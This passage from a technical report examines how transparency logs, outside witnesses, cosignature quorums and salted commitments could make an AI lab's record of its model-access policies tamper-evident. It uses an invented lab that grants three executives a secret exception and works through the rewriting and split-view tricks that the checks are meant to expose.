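Git's linked identifiers also form a hash chain, so an outsider could keep a recent identifier instead of a checkpoint. But to check a later history against it, the outsider would need the record of every commit (saved change) since then, including the authors' names and their descriptions of the changes.

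Authors can also sign their commits. If several employees signed the lab's seven versions, an administrator who rewrote version 4 would have to recreate all later commits, but could not reproduce colleagues' signatures without their private keys. This makes a secret rewrite harder, but the lab could issue new keys or tell its staff to sign again. Many git repositories still use SHA-1, an older hash method for which researchers published a collision in 2017.

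### Logs of software releases

Binary transparency applies the same tree to software. A publisher enters the hash of each release in a log, and users check that the log contains the hash of the program they received. To give one person an altered version, a company would have to either log its hash, which others might find, or leave it out and have the user's check fail. *Transparency Logs*, from transparency.dev, gives the example of a database for the programming language Go that records a hash for each version of a software package. Anyone can download the log and check that no version has two different hashes.

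Google runs several such logs for Android. One contains an erroneous test entry, at index 39, which Google says it cannot delete. Google presents this as proof that nobody can hide malicious entries either, but that is true only if outsiders have kept earlier checkpoints. Google could build a new log without the entry, but it would be inconsistent with the roots Google had already signed.

Ready-to-use software for building transparency logs already exists. Google uses Tessera, an open-source library, for its current log of Android apps. Tessera stores the tree in "tiles", small files that each hold up to 256 hashes. A reader's software downloads the tiles it needs and computes the proofs itself, so the operator can publish the log as ordinary files on a web server. An earlier version of Google's log had 1,797,152 entries when the company archived it, and an inclusion proof for any of them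 needs at most 21 hashes. The invented lab's seven versions would fit in a single tile.

### What the proofs depend on

The proofs are reliable only if nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash. That is a safe assumption for SHA-256 today, but a court might consult a lab's policy history decades from now. The 2013 specification required SHA-256, while the 2021 one lets each log choose from a list of approved hash algorithms. Old entries need protection too. Bayer and colleagues proposed time-stamping a document again, together with its original certificate, before the old method fails. This corrected Haber and Stornetta's earlier advice to renew the certificate alone, which would not work if attackers learned to produce collisions, because the old certificate could then fit a different document. A lab could do the same by entering the full record of every old version, with its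 old proof, in a new log that uses a stronger hash.

Even with a strong hash, the lab can build a different tree because it has all seven entries and the signing key. To rewrite version 4, it needs to recompute only four hashes (L4, N34, N1234 and R7), then sign the new root with a date of its choosing. It can also replace its own copies of the older checkpoints. Every inclusion and consistency proof within the new log will then work.

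A consistency proof is therefore useful only when it starts from a checkpoint that the lab cannot replace. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one party checking the log is incorruptible, and they warn that an operator can freely tamper with entries if it knows nobody will check their checkpoints. In the example, detecting the change depends on the university keeping R4 and asking for a proof in June.

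Even then, the university learns only that the log it sees has grown without changes to earlier entries. It does not learn whether the rules in the log are acceptable, or whether the board member sees the same log. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 specification that a log's operator can evade their checks by showing inconsistent versions of the log to different people. They leave the remedy to other mechanisms, such as having several outside parties sign the same checkpoint.

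## What do outside witnesses add, and how many are needed?

Outside witnesses can stop a lab from showing its board one policy history while its access software follows another. Each witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for a log, and signs a new one only if it extends the old one. If readers accept only checkpoints that enough witnesses have signed, the lab cannot get two conflicting histories accepted. With five witnesses, readers should require at least four signatures. The lab then couldn't get conflicting histories accepted even if two witnesses colluded with it, and the log would keep working if one witness went offline.

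### Two logs that both look valid

Suppose the invented lab keeps two logs of its access policy and signs checkpoints for both with the same key. Log A has all seven versions, including version 4, the two-day exception for three executives. The enforcement point follows log A. The board member sees log B, which leaves out versions 4 and 5:

```
Log A (enforcement point):  1  2  3  4  5  6  7
Log B (board member):       1  2  3  6  7
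```

In June the board member checks log B and finds nothing wrong. The lab's signature is genuine, and every version has a valid inclusion proof.

An investigator can detect the fraud only by comparing a checkpoint from log A with one from log B. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for signed checkpoints, forbids a log's operator to sign two that conflict, so a conflicting pair is evidence against the lab. The best evidence is a pair of the same size. Log A had five entries on 5 March, and log B has five in June. If the lab signed a different root for each, the two checkpoints prove that it cheated, without anyone having to reveal the policy. If the sizes differ, the investigator also needs some hashes from the longer log to compute the root it had at the smaller size.

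The board member can't easily make this comparison, because the lab controls what the enforcement point sends out. Witnesses get around this by adding dated signatures, called cosignatures, to each checkpoint before anyone relies on it. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, a guide to adding a log to a small web service, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda argues that a log without protection against split views is "just a complicated signature algorithm with no strong transparency properties".

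Cosignatures protect only readers who require them. If the enforcement point accepts a policy without cosignatures, the lab can run one log privately and show the witnesses only a different one.

### How a witness checks a log

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, sets out what the two sides exchange. On 3 March, when the lab adds version 4, the witness has a record of the three-version log. The exchange then goes as follows:

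1. The lab sends the witness the size of the last checkpoint that this witness cosigned (three), a consistency proof (L3, L4 and N12), and the new signed checkpoint (size four, root R4).
2. The witness checks the lab's signature against the public key it has on file.
3. It compares the old size with its own record. If they differ, it refuses to sign and returns the size it has, so that an honest lab that lost track can send the right proof.
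4. It uses the consistency proof to check that the four-version log begins with the three versions it already knew about. If the old and new sizes are equal, the roots must be identical.
5. It saves the new checkpoint in place of the old one.
6. It returns a cosignature containing the current date and time.

The lab attaches the cosignatures to the checkpoint. The board member's software has the witnesses' public keys, so it can check the cosignatures without contacting anyone.

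Suppose the witness has followed log A up to version 7, and in June the lab asks it to cosign log B. The witness refuses because log B has only five entries, fewer than the seven it has already seen. The lab could add three trivial changes to bring log B to eight entries, but it would then have to prove that the first seven have the root R7. They do not, so the lab cannot produce a valid proof.

The witness must check and save the new checkpoint in a single step before it replies. Suppose its record stands at two versions, and the lab sends it checkpoints for three and five versions of log A at the same time. Software that checks and saves separately could approve both, save the five-version checkpoint, and then overwrite it with the three-version one. The witness would then have no record that it had cosigned version 4, so it would later cosign log B as well.

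A witness receives only hashes, so it cannot judge the policy and would cosign version 4 just as it would a spelling correction. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware (the software built into devices), where a witness can't check that the logged firmware is legitimate. Checking the content is the job of a monitor, which reads the entries themselves.

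A single cosignature also reveals little about the log's past, since it may be the witness's first. Niels Möller discussed this on the mailing list of Sigsum, a free software project for transparency logs. In his view, a cosignature is meant to show that the operator has published an entry in a way that is hard to "un-publish". If the lab later tries to erase the entry, the witness will notice.

### How many cosignatures should readers require?

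The quorum is the number of cosignatures that readers require. Let *n* be the number of witnesses on the readers' list, *k* the quorum, and *f* the number of dishonest witnesses, who will cosign both log A and log B if the lab asks. An honest witness will cosign at most one of two conflicting checkpoints.

The lab can therefore collect at most one cosignature from each of the *n* − *f* honest witnesses and two from each of the *f* dishonest ones:

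`(n − f) + 2f = n + f`

To get both logs accepted, it needs *k* cosignatures on each, or 2*k* altogether. The split can succeed only if:

`2k ≤ n + f`

So a split is impossible if:

`f < 2k − n`

With a quorum of *k* out of *n* witnesses, the lab can still get a checkpoint accepted when up to *n* − *k* witnesses are offline.

| Quorum | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Outages survived | Dishonest witnesses tolerated if honest ones compare checkpoints |
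|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 of 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Requiring cosignatures from a simple majority, such as three of five witnesses, fails if even one witness is dishonest. The lab can show log A to two of the honest witnesses and log B to the other two. The dishonest witness cosigns both, so each log has three cosignatures.

The honest witnesses could still discover this by comparing checkpoints. Two of them hold a checkpoint from log A and two hold one from log B, all signed by the lab, and no consistency proof can connect the two logs. Each log must have at least one honest cosignature unless the dishonest witnesses can fill a quorum by themselves, which is why the last column of the table is *k* − 1. But the protocol does not require witnesses to compare checkpoints, and doing so exposes the fraud only after the board has accepted log B. A lab's witnesses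 could agree to email one another their latest checkpoints every week.

A dishonest witness can also refuse to cosign anything, which has the same effect as an outage. A 4-of-5 quorum withstands two witnesses who sign both logs, but only one who refuses to sign. In 2023, Möller worked out that a quorum must include more than two thirds of the witnesses to withstand the same number of dishonest witnesses in either case. The smallest quorums that meet this rule are 4-of-5 and 7-of-9 for groups of five and nine, and a group needs at least four witnesses to withstand the loss of one.

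Different readers can use different quorums. Valsorda describes a system in which ordinary users require three cosignatures out of ten, and notes that monitors must then get at least eight. The two quorums have to add up to more than ten because each honest witness will cosign only one side of a split. A lab with nine witnesses could let its enforcement point accept five cosignatures and give the board checkpoints with eight. The lab could then change its policy even with four witnesses offline, and a split would still require four dishonest ones. However, the board would have to wait for the slower witnesses, and the witness protocol doesn't specify how monitors should obtain the extra cosignatures.

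This arithmetic assumes that witnesses fail independently. In January 2025, Rasmus Dahlberg proposed an 8-of-15 quorum on the Sigsum mailing list for a set of identical witness devices. Möller replied that an attacker who controlled the log and just one device could get two conflicting versions of the log accepted, by showing each version to seven of the other devices and having the compromised one sign both. He still thought the proposal reasonable, because the easiest attack was probably a software update that could compromise all fifteen devices as easily as one, so a higher quorum might add little. Dahlberg (2025) answered that he had meant the rule for ordinary users, and that monitors should behave differently.

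For a lab's log, readers should count independent organisations rather than devices or signing keys, because five witnesses with the same owner may provide no more assurance than one.

### Passing off an old checkpoint as current

A lab can hide version 4 for a while even if every witness is honest. On 4 March it could show the board the three-version checkpoint, with genuine cosignatures from February, and claim that nothing had changed since. Sigsum's *2021 08 31 checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021), a set of design notes, describes this attack and notes that it leaves no misbehaviour by the log or the witnesses to prove afterwards. The lab has withheld its latest checkpoint but signed nothing false.

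Readers can solve this by rejecting checkpoints whose cosignatures are too old. The lab must then get fresh cosignatures on a schedule, even when its policy has not changed. Valsorda's service does this once a day if it has no new entries. His original code didn't check for old checkpoints, but he later added the check in 15 lines. If the board accepted only checkpoints from the past 24 hours, the lab could conceal version 4 in this way for at most a day.

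### Blockchains, multiple logs and gossip

A public blockchain could replace named witnesses. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* (Zhou, 2024) describes a prototype for Sigstore, which keeps a public log of software signatures. The prototype sends each new checkpoint and its consistency proof to a small program on Scroll, a network that records its own state on the Ethereum blockchain. The program accepts the checkpoint only if the proof is valid, so everyone who consults it sees the same sequence. Zhou used Scroll because it was 20 to 100 times cheaper than using Ethereum directly.

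Zhou argues against fixed lists of witnesses because a government could order all the organisations on the list to cooperate. This worry is reasonable for an AI lab whose models interest governments. Ethereum had more than a million validators, the participants that check its records, when Zhou wrote in August 2024, although one operator can run many of them. But a blockchain brings fees and complicated software, and a board member who reads it through someone else's website has to trust that website. The program also only rejects a bad checkpoint, while a university that received one could telephone the regulator.

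Another option is to enter each policy version in several logs run by different outsiders. Web browsers already require this for website certificates. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) found that the major browsers trust a pool of seven or eight logs and require every certificate to carry signed promises from two of them to record it. An attacker can choose which two, so the scheme is safe only if no two logs in the pool collude with the attacker, which is harder to guarantee in a larger pool.

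A lab could avoid this by naming three outside logs and requiring every version to appear in all of them. If the board read all three, one honest operator would be enough to expose version 4. But a single outage would block policy changes, and each operator would have to store and serve the whole log, whereas a witness needs to store only one checkpoint per log.

The simplest alternative to witnesses is gossip, in which readers compare the checkpoints they have received. It has never worked well on the web, because browsers have no standard way to contact one another. Valsorda argued in his 2024 conference talk, *Modern Transparency Logs*, that gossip does not protect against the compromise of a system. A lab's log would have few readers, and a board member, an auditor and a regulator could easily exchange checkpoints by email. But the enforcement point is inside the lab, and the lab could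 block or alter whatever the enforcement point sends them. Gossip is therefore easy to add alongside witnesses, but it is a poor replacement for them.

### What the 2026 formal analysis proved

Treitz and Künnemann also tested how well Certificate Transparency identifies wrongdoers. They wanted the evidence to identify everyone responsible when a browser accepts a false certificate, without blaming anyone innocent. They used Tamarin, software that searches a model of a protocol for attacks and can sometimes prove that none exist. Their model assumes that nobody can break the hashes or forge signatures.

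Ordinary Certificate Transparency meets this standard if the logs and the monitor are honest, but not if a log operator is dishonest. Tamarin found an attack in which a corrupt certificate authority issues a false certificate and a corrupt log operator hides it from the monitor, which then has nobody to blame.

Treitz and Künnemann then analysed an auditing scheme that Google has added to its Chrome browser. Some users send Google a random sample of the certificates they encounter, together with the logs' signed promises to publish them. They proved that, for every certificate audited, the evidence identifies the guilty parties even if the logs are dishonest. The proof still requires an honest monitor, because a dishonest one could receive a false certificate and do nothing. If the monitor also had to sign a receipt for what it had seen, the evidence could incriminate it too, but this addition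 has only been sketched.

Gossip, in which browsers shared checkpoints with a monitor, did less well. It could identify a log operator who had shown different people different logs, but could not establish whether the certificate authority had done anything wrong, because a checkpoint does not contain the certificate.

Treitz and Künnemann's models do not include cosigning witnesses, so they neither confirm nor refute the quorum rule above. But in a clear parallel to their result on gossip, conflicting checkpoints would prove that the lab kept two histories, not that three executives had unmonitored access. Proving the access would also require the text of version 4 and its inclusion proof.

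An outside auditor could take a random sample of the enforcement point's decisions, with the policy text behind each one, and check that the text is in the log the board sees. If the auditor checks each decision with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one of *m* decisions made under version 4 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. With a 5% sample and 50 requests by the executives, that is about 92%. This assumes the lab gives the auditor a true list of decisions.

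### The witnesses available in 2025 and 2026

The first large group of witnesses ran OmniWitness, a program from Google's TrustFabric team. According to Transparency.dev, OmniWitness followed several existing logs, including those of Sigstore, Android and the programming language Go. Its operators had trouble keeping the software and the list of logs up to date.

TrustFabric's next project was ArmoredWitness, a small purpose-built device that custodians around the world can plug in and leave running. Anyone can inspect its hardware and software designs, and its developers record each firmware release in a transparency log. Fifteen devices are in use. But Transparency.dev acknowledges that only TrustFabric's reputation backs them, so they are less independent than having fifteen custodians might make them seem.

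The Witness Network, a public directory, now connects logs with witnesses run by several organisations. An operator asks to add its log to a shared list, and participating witnesses then accept its checkpoints automatically. Valsorda's service joined this way, and collecting cosignatures added less than a second to each update.

His service requires cosignatures from two of three witnesses, run by TrustFabric, the Swedish VPN company Mullvad, and his own organisation, Geomys. Geomys also runs the log. If Geomys were dishonest, it could cosign two conflicting versions of the log, then get TrustFabric to cosign one and Mullvad the other. That hardly matters for a demonstration, but a lab should not count a witness it controls toward the required number.

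Many public witnesses are not ready for serious use. In April 2026, Google listed one witness for development and one for staging, the last stage of testing, and was still preparing its production witness. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that the witness has "decent odds of encountering bugs", and nobody gets a phone alert when it fails. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, which announced a new version of its log, described built-in witnessing as still to come.

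Sigsum is closer to everyday use. In February 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) introduced ready-made lists of logs and witnesses, each with its own quorum, so users no longer have to copy these settings by hand. The first list for production use has three witnesses, run by the Swedish companies Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent company. Sigsum hopes to add more independent witnesses to later lists.

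A lab could therefore use existing specifications and software, but it might struggle to find five independent production witnesses in these networks and would probably have to recruit some itself. Witnessing takes little work, since a witness stores little data and never has to read the policy.

### When witnesses fail

If the enforcement point requires a quorum, witness outages can delay policy changes. With witnesses that are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, a 3-of-5 quorum would be unavailable for about five minutes a year, a 4-of-5 quorum for nearly nine hours, and a 7-of-9 quorum for about 42 minutes. Requiring all five cosignatures would block changes for about 18 days a year.

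Even a short delay could be serious if the lab needs to cut off a stolen account. The enforcement point could remove access immediately and wait for cosignatures only when a change gives somebody more access or weakens monitoring. The lab could also detect failing witnesses early with Geomys' free *Witness Uptime Monitoring* service, which sends a witness a test checkpoint and checks for a fresh, valid signature.

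A witness that loses its records is more dangerous than one that goes offline. Suppose a witness cosigned log A until April, then accidentally wiped its database. With nothing to compare against the lab's next checkpoint, it will accept log B. It then counts as dishonest under the quorum rule because it has cosigned both logs, even though its staff may be honest. Restoring an old backup could have the same effect. Google warns that it may reset its development witness without notice, so that witness is unsuitable for a lab's log.

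A new witness also has to trust the first checkpoint it receives. Transparency.dev's *The GCP OmniWitness* strongly recommends that every new witness generate a new key. A witness that has lost its records should also generate a new key, so that readers do not assume its records are complete. It could also get the latest cosigned checkpoint from the other witnesses before it starts signing again, instead of relying on the lab.

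If a witness loses its private key, it can no longer sign, and readers have to add its new key to their lists. If somebody steals the key, the thief can sign anything in the witness's name and put false dates on cosignatures. Some protections against theft make outages more likely. Geomys, for example, keeps its witness's key on an encrypted disk that staff must unlock by hand after a restart, and the witness stays offline until they do. IPng Networks, which promises to run its testing witness until December 2029, replaces the key every year.

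Every replacement gives a dishonest lab an opportunity to show different readers different logs, because the quorum rule assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. Suppose a lab with a 4-of-5 quorum replaces three witnesses at once. The three departing witnesses and one of the two who stay could cosign log A, while the three newcomers and the other one who stays cosign log B. Both logs would reach four cosignatures even if every witness were honest. If the lab replaced only one witness, the old and new lists would include six witnesses in total. The two logs would still need eight cosignatures, so at least two witnesses would have to be dishonest and sign both.

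Readers therefore need to know when the witness list changes and who changed it. Sigsum's practice is never to alter a released list, and to publish any new list under a new name. A lab could go further by recording each change to its witness list in the log and having the existing witnesses cosign the change before the new list takes effect.

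## What would each log entry record, and could the rules stay confidential?

Each entry would record a fingerprint of the complete access policy, what the policy covers, when it applies, who wrote and approved it, why, and which version it replaces. The rules could stay confidential if the lab logged a salted fingerprint, which commits the lab to one text without revealing it, and showed the original only to an auditor. Outsiders would still learn when the policy changes.

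### The fields of an entry

For version 4 of the invented lab's policy, the entry could contain the following:

| Field | Content for version 4 |
|---|---|
| Policy | Hash of the complete policy |
| Previous version | Hash of the entry for version 3 |
| Scope | The models, weights and systems that the policy covers |
| Author | The employee who wrote the change |
| Approvers | Their signatures on all the other fields |
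| Reason | "Urgent work on a security flaw" |
| Applies from | 3 March, 09:00 |
| Applies until | 5 March, 09:00 |

The policy hash is useful only if the lab always writes the policy down in exactly the same way, which programmers call a fixed serialisation. Two files that list the same three executives in different orders mean the same thing but have different hashes. Without a fixed serialisation, an honest lab might be unable to reproduce its own hash years later, and a dishonest one could blame a mismatch on formatting. For JSON, a common format for structured text, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme fixes the order of field names and how numbers are written. It doesn't reorder lists, so the lab would need its own rule for sorting names.

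The tree already fixes the order of entries, but a lab might keep several policies in one log, such as one for model weights and another for unreleased models. The hash of the previous entry lets a reader follow a single policy and notice if two versions are both recorded as replacing version 3. The scope field stops the lab from arguing later that a different policy covered the model in question.

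Approvers should sign all the other fields, so that nobody can move their signatures to a different version. Readers should check the signatures on each version against the approval rule in the version before it. Otherwise, if version 3 required two people to approve any change to the policy and version 4 reduced this to one, the lab could approve version 4 with a single signature and claim to have followed the rule.

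The lab might give a false reason, but it has to choose that reason when it makes the entry. If the entry for version 4 gives no reason, or cites a product demonstration, the lab will struggle to persuade the board in June that it was dealing with a security emergency.

Nobody can fill in a field later, so if the lab doesn't know on 3 March when the exception will end, it has to leave "applies until" blank, and the start date of version 5 then marks the end. If the lab does know, the enforcement point can withdraw the access automatically. The start and end dates are the lab's own claims. The witnesses' dated cosignatures give independent evidence of when the entry existed, so a rule that applies from 1 March but has no cosignature before June is visibly retroactive.

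### Memberships, exceptions and labels

The hash has to cover much more than the written rules, because access can widen without any change to their text. Suppose a rule lets members of Project A use an unreleased model. The lab could give the three executives access by adding them to the project. It could also widen access by adding a whole department to a group that already belongs to the project, or by giving an automated account a member's permissions.

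Changing a model's label can have the same effect. If the rule requires two approvers for any model labelled "unreleased", an administrator can relabel the model "internal tool", and the requirement no longer applies. An exception stored in a separate system, such as a list of accounts that the monitoring software ignores, can also override a rule that looks strict.

The lab should hash every part of the policy together, including exceptions and model labels. If the policy relies on a list from another system, such as a staff directory that determines who is on "the security team", the entry has to cover the actual names. Otherwise a change in the directory would alter access without producing a new version. The lab should also record which version of the software interprets the policy code, because an update could change the effect of an unchanged rule.

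This creates many more entries. A lab with thousands of employees may change its membership lists dozens of times a day. The tree can easily handle that many entries, but people can't read them all with equal care, so the lab could mark which part of the policy each entry changes.

### Hiding the text with a salt

A plain hash does not keep a guessable text secret, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the log. A complete access policy is too long to guess from scratch, but a former employee who kept an earlier version would only have to guess what changed.

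Suppose the former employee suspects that the lab gave three people special access in March. There are 9,880 ways to choose three people from 40 senior staff. Allowing for ten models, monitoring on or off, one or two approvers, and 30 possible end dates gives:

`9,880 × 10 × 2 × 2 × 30 = 11,856,000 guesses`

A laptop can hash that many short texts in seconds, though it would need hours if the policy were a megabyte long. A witness could try the same thing, because the consistency proof it received on 3 March contains L4, the hash of the whole entry for version 4.

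The usual defence is a salt, a long random number that the lab generates for each text and keeps secret. The lab hashes the salt and the text together:

`C4 = H(salt4 || policy4)`

The result, C4, is a commitment, and it replaces the plain hash in the entry. The salt is 256 random bits, so the former employee can't confirm a correct guess about the executives without also guessing the salt. The lab can't substitute a different text later, because it would need to find another salt and text with the same hash.

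In June, the lab gives an auditor the text of version 4, its salt, the entry and the inclusion proof. The auditor hashes the salt and the text, and checks that the result equals C4 in the entry. The auditor then uses the inclusion proof to check that the entry is in the log. If the lab hands over a doctored text that requires two approvers, the first check fails.

Each version needs a new salt. If the lab reused one and version 5 restored the rules from version 3, the two versions would have the same commitment, and anyone could see that the lab had changed something on 3 March and changed it back two days later. An auditor who had received the salt for version 3 could also use it to check guesses about version 4.

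The lab has to hide the other sensitive fields too. The reason for a change may reveal a security flaw, and the scope may reveal the name of an unannounced model. Signatures are less obviously revealing, but anyone with the employees' public keys could try each key until one fitted. The entry could therefore contain several commitments, each with its own salt:

```
version      4
previous     L3
C_rules      H(salt_a || rules, code and cloud permissions)
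C_members    H(salt_b || membership lists and exceptions)
C_labels     H(salt_c || labels for models and systems)
C_record     H(salt_d || scope, author, approvals, reason, dates)
```

Separate commitments let the lab show somebody one part of the policy and withhold the rest. For example, a regulator could check who had access on 4 March without seeing the code that protects the weights. Different readers would then receive different amounts of information:

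| Reader | Receives | Can check |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Checkpoints and consistency proofs | That earlier entries are unchanged |
| Public | Entries containing commitments | How many versions there are, and in what order |
| Auditor | Every text and salt | What every recorded version said |
| Board member or court | Texts and salts for the dates in question | What the recorded rule was on 4 March |

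A commitment to nonsense looks the same as a commitment to a policy, so the lab could commit to a page of random letters and nobody would know until they asked to see the text. An auditor should therefore open entries routinely, soon after the lab makes them. The auditor must also be able to judge what the text means, and the enforcement point must apply the policy that the lab logged, but commitments can't ensure either.

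### What the entries still reveal

The public can see when the lab adds each entry. A competitor might guess from a burst of entries that a product is coming, and a foreign intelligence service might learn when the lab makes emergency exceptions.

The lab could hide when its policy changes by adding an entry every hour, whether or not anything had changed. An entry without a change would commit to the current policy again with new salts, so outsiders couldn't tell it from a real change. This would add 8,760 entries a year, and an inclusion proof in a log of that size needs at most 14 hashes. New permissions would have to wait up to an hour, but removals could still take effect immediately, as during a witness outage.

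Entries can also reveal the size of a change if they include an encrypted copy of the policy, which the lab might add so that the text can't go missing. The copy would grow with the policy unless the lab padded every copy to the same length. A commitment alone doesn't reveal the size because it is always 32 bytes. Separate commitments for each part of the policy also reveal which parts changed if the lab reuses the old commitments for unchanged parts. The lab can prevent this by using a new salt for every part in each entry.

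Alternatively, the lab could keep the entries private and send only checkpoints and proofs to its witnesses. The witnesses would still see the number and timing of the entries, but the public wouldn't. The log would be less useful, because journalists, researchers and former employees couldn't check it themselves.

### If the salt or the text disappears

If the lab destroys the text of version 4, nobody can reconstruct it from the commitment. If the lab destroys only the salt, it may still have the right text but can no longer prove that this is the text it logged. In both cases the log remains valid, and anyone can see that a fourth version existed and roughly when the lab logged it, but not its contents.

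A lab with something to hide might leave an entry unopened rather than reveal an embarrassing text. The agreement with the auditor should therefore treat a failure to open an entry as a breach in itself. A better precaution is to give the auditor the text and salt when the lab makes the entry. If the lab doesn't want one outsider to hold everything, it can encrypt the copy and divide the key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it.

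The lab could also calculate all its salts from one master secret, which is easier to back up than thousands of separate numbers. But anyone who stole the master secret could test guesses against every version. The lab also could not make one entry permanently unreadable, because anyone with the master secret could recalculate its salt.

A lab may have good reason to make an entry unreadable, since membership lists contain employees' names and European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. If the lab destroys the text and the salt, the commitment stays in the tree unchanged, but nobody can connect it to a person. To erase one name without losing the rest of the list, the lab would need a separate salt for each name. It could put the salted names in a separate small tree and log only that tree's root.

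### Earlier designs for accountable secrecy

Courts have a similar problem with secret surveillance orders. American judges often seal these orders and forbid technology companies to tell the people affected, so the public can't easily see how often the courts approve surveillance. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which judges, investigators and companies publish cryptographic commitments to their actions. They can then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that those actions are consistent with one another without revealing the underlying data. The courts can also calculate national totals together without revealing any one judge's figures.

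An AI lab could use such a proof to show that a hidden policy version requires two approvers for every unreleased model. If version 4 dropped that requirement, the lab could produce the proof for versions 1 to 3 but not for version 4, and the public would notice the gap without reading the rules. This works only for requirements stated precisely enough for a computer to check. Someone would also have to check that the model was still labeled "unreleased".

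*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) applies the same tools to automated decisions, such as choosing winners in a visa lottery. An agency first commits to its decision rule and can later prove that it applied this rule to a particular person's case, even if it has to keep the rule secret so that people can't game it. The proof shows that the agency didn't invent the rule afterwards or use a special one for that person. It doesn't show that the rule is fair or that the information about the person was correct. A lab could similarly prove that version 4 permitted an executive's request, but the proof wouldn't show whether the lab should have adopted version 4.

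VAMS, a system by Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018), logs requests for confidential data such as medical and phone records. People can check who has asked for their data, auditors can look for breaches of policy, and the public can verify published statistics. Its designers built one prototype on a blockchain and another on Trillian, Google's software for transparency logs. The Trillian version handled up to 102 transactions a second, compared with 40 for the blockchain version.

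All three designs let outsiders check something useful about the content while keeping it secret. In each, cryptography can show that the logged actions are consistent, but not that people logged all their actions. A judge can sign an order without publishing a commitment, and an administrator may be able to copy medical records without making a logged request.

### Germany's plan for a log of access rules

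Germany's IT Planning Council, which coordinates the digital services of the federal and state governments, has a detailed plan for a log of access rules, though not for AI. The council wants a common system for deciding which software may use shared services such as government mailboxes and payments. The design, IT-Planungsrat's *Zielarchitektur föderale API-Autorisierungsinfrastruktur* (2026), is dated 29 May 2026 and belongs to the council's decision 2026/16. One of its principles is that trust should rest on protocols and processes, not on the assumption that institutions always follow the rules.

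This system is still only planned. *Föderale API-Autorisierungsinfrastruktur* (Hoose and Altmann, 2026), a presentation prepared for the council's June meeting, sets out a six-step roadmap that begins with a demonstration using mock components, followed by a trial with one real service. The log is added only in an extension of that trial, and the complete system goes live in the last step. The planned budget is €500,000 for about nine months.

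Under the plan, a central system stores the rules, and each service runs its own decision point, a program that decides whether a request is allowed. The rules mostly refer to attributes, such as properties of the software making the request, rather than to individual programs. A change to an attribute can therefore widen access without a change to the rule.

The log therefore covers more than the rules. IT-Planungsrat lists three kinds of event:

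- The creation, change and deletion of rules, and which version the central system delivered to each decision point.
- Administrative actions, such as registering software, blocking an organisation, or withdrawing and restoring access.
- Changes to organisations' attributes and levels of trust, and to connections with outside identity services.

An AI lab should keep delivery records like those in the German design. In that design, decision points fetch new rules at intervals and keep using their last copy if the central system fails, so a rule that starts on 3 March may reach one service that morning and another the next day. If a lab has several enforcement points, the "applies from" date in the entry won't show which version each one was using.

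The log shows which rules a service received, but not what the service did with them. The short version of the design explicitly excludes events at the individual services, where the decision points are. The long version, also from IT-Planungsrat, is less clear, because it gives permission decisions as an example of what the log records. A draft specification from the Dutch government agency Logius (2026) defines a record for each decision to allow or refuse a request, so that organisations can reconstruct and replay past decisions. Replaying a decision correctly requires the rule that applied at the time, so a log of decisions and a history of rules would complement each other.

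Outside auditors can read the whole German log and check its proofs without special privileges. Nobody can remove an entry, so even a mistaken or abusive administrative action stays on record. IT-Planungsrat describes this as deliberate. It has provisionally chosen Tessera, the library behind Google's Android log, but wants to test it first because most experience with Tessera comes from website certificates and software signing.

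The log would run in a separate environment from the systems it records, but one body would manage them all. That body could show different auditors different logs unless somebody compared checkpoints. The plan leaves open whether to use witnesses, which fields each entry would contain, how to serialise them, and how long to keep the data.

The hardest open question is how to reconcile a permanent log with the right to erasure. *Baustein 43 „Protokollieren“* (Datenschutz MV, 2026), guidance from the data protection authority of the German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, includes archiving and deleting log data in its definition of logging.

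In *Trust in Protocols, Not Institutions*, a commentary on the German design, Lane (2026) reports that the central log will contain no personal or organisational data. The project's decision summaries support this, since ADR-020 keeps both out of the central log and leaves tracing individuals to protected local logs. Lane adds that the central log will hold hashes and signatures in place of the sensitive content, but this isn't in the summaries, and the entry format is still undecided.

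The decision is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan, because it is unclear how a log could record that the central system has blocked an organisation, or changed its attributes, without containing any data about organisations. The list of open questions still includes which fields might contain personal data. Replacing names with code numbers would help, but the numbers would still count as personal data for anyone who could look up the people behind them.

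If the central entry leaves out names and only a local log shows who changed a rule, whoever runs the local log may be able to alter the name. The central entry could prevent this by including a salted commitment to the local record. When the retention period ended, the operator could delete the record and its salt, but the project would still need to establish whether that satisfies the law.

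## Would a rewritten, deleted or backdated rule be caught?

An outsider could catch a rewritten or deleted rule by comparing the altered history with a checkpoint made after the lab logged the original, but someone has to keep such a checkpoint and someone has to make the comparison. They could detect backdating if a cosigned checkpoint from after the rule's supposed start doesn't contain the rule. With hourly checkpoints, a lab could still backdate a rule by almost an hour. No log can show when the lab wrote a rule or first applied it.

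### When a checkpoint protects an entry

Suppose the invented lab logs version 4 at 08:40 on 3 March, 20 minutes before the three executives' exception begins, and the witnesses cosign a checkpoint every hour on the hour. The lab can rewrite or delete version 4 without contradicting any record outside its control until 09:00, when the witnesses cosign and keep a checkpoint that any later rewrite or deletion would contradict. The 20-minute gap does little harm if the enforcement point accepts only cosigned versions, because a version that the lab withdraws before 09:00 never gave anyone access.

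Witnesses make the comparison whenever the lab asks them for a new cosignature. A university that only files the checkpoints it receives does not make it, nor does a board member who reads the policy on the lab's intranet. The lab could therefore show the board member a doctored version 4 for years, even though the university's archive held proof of the forgery.

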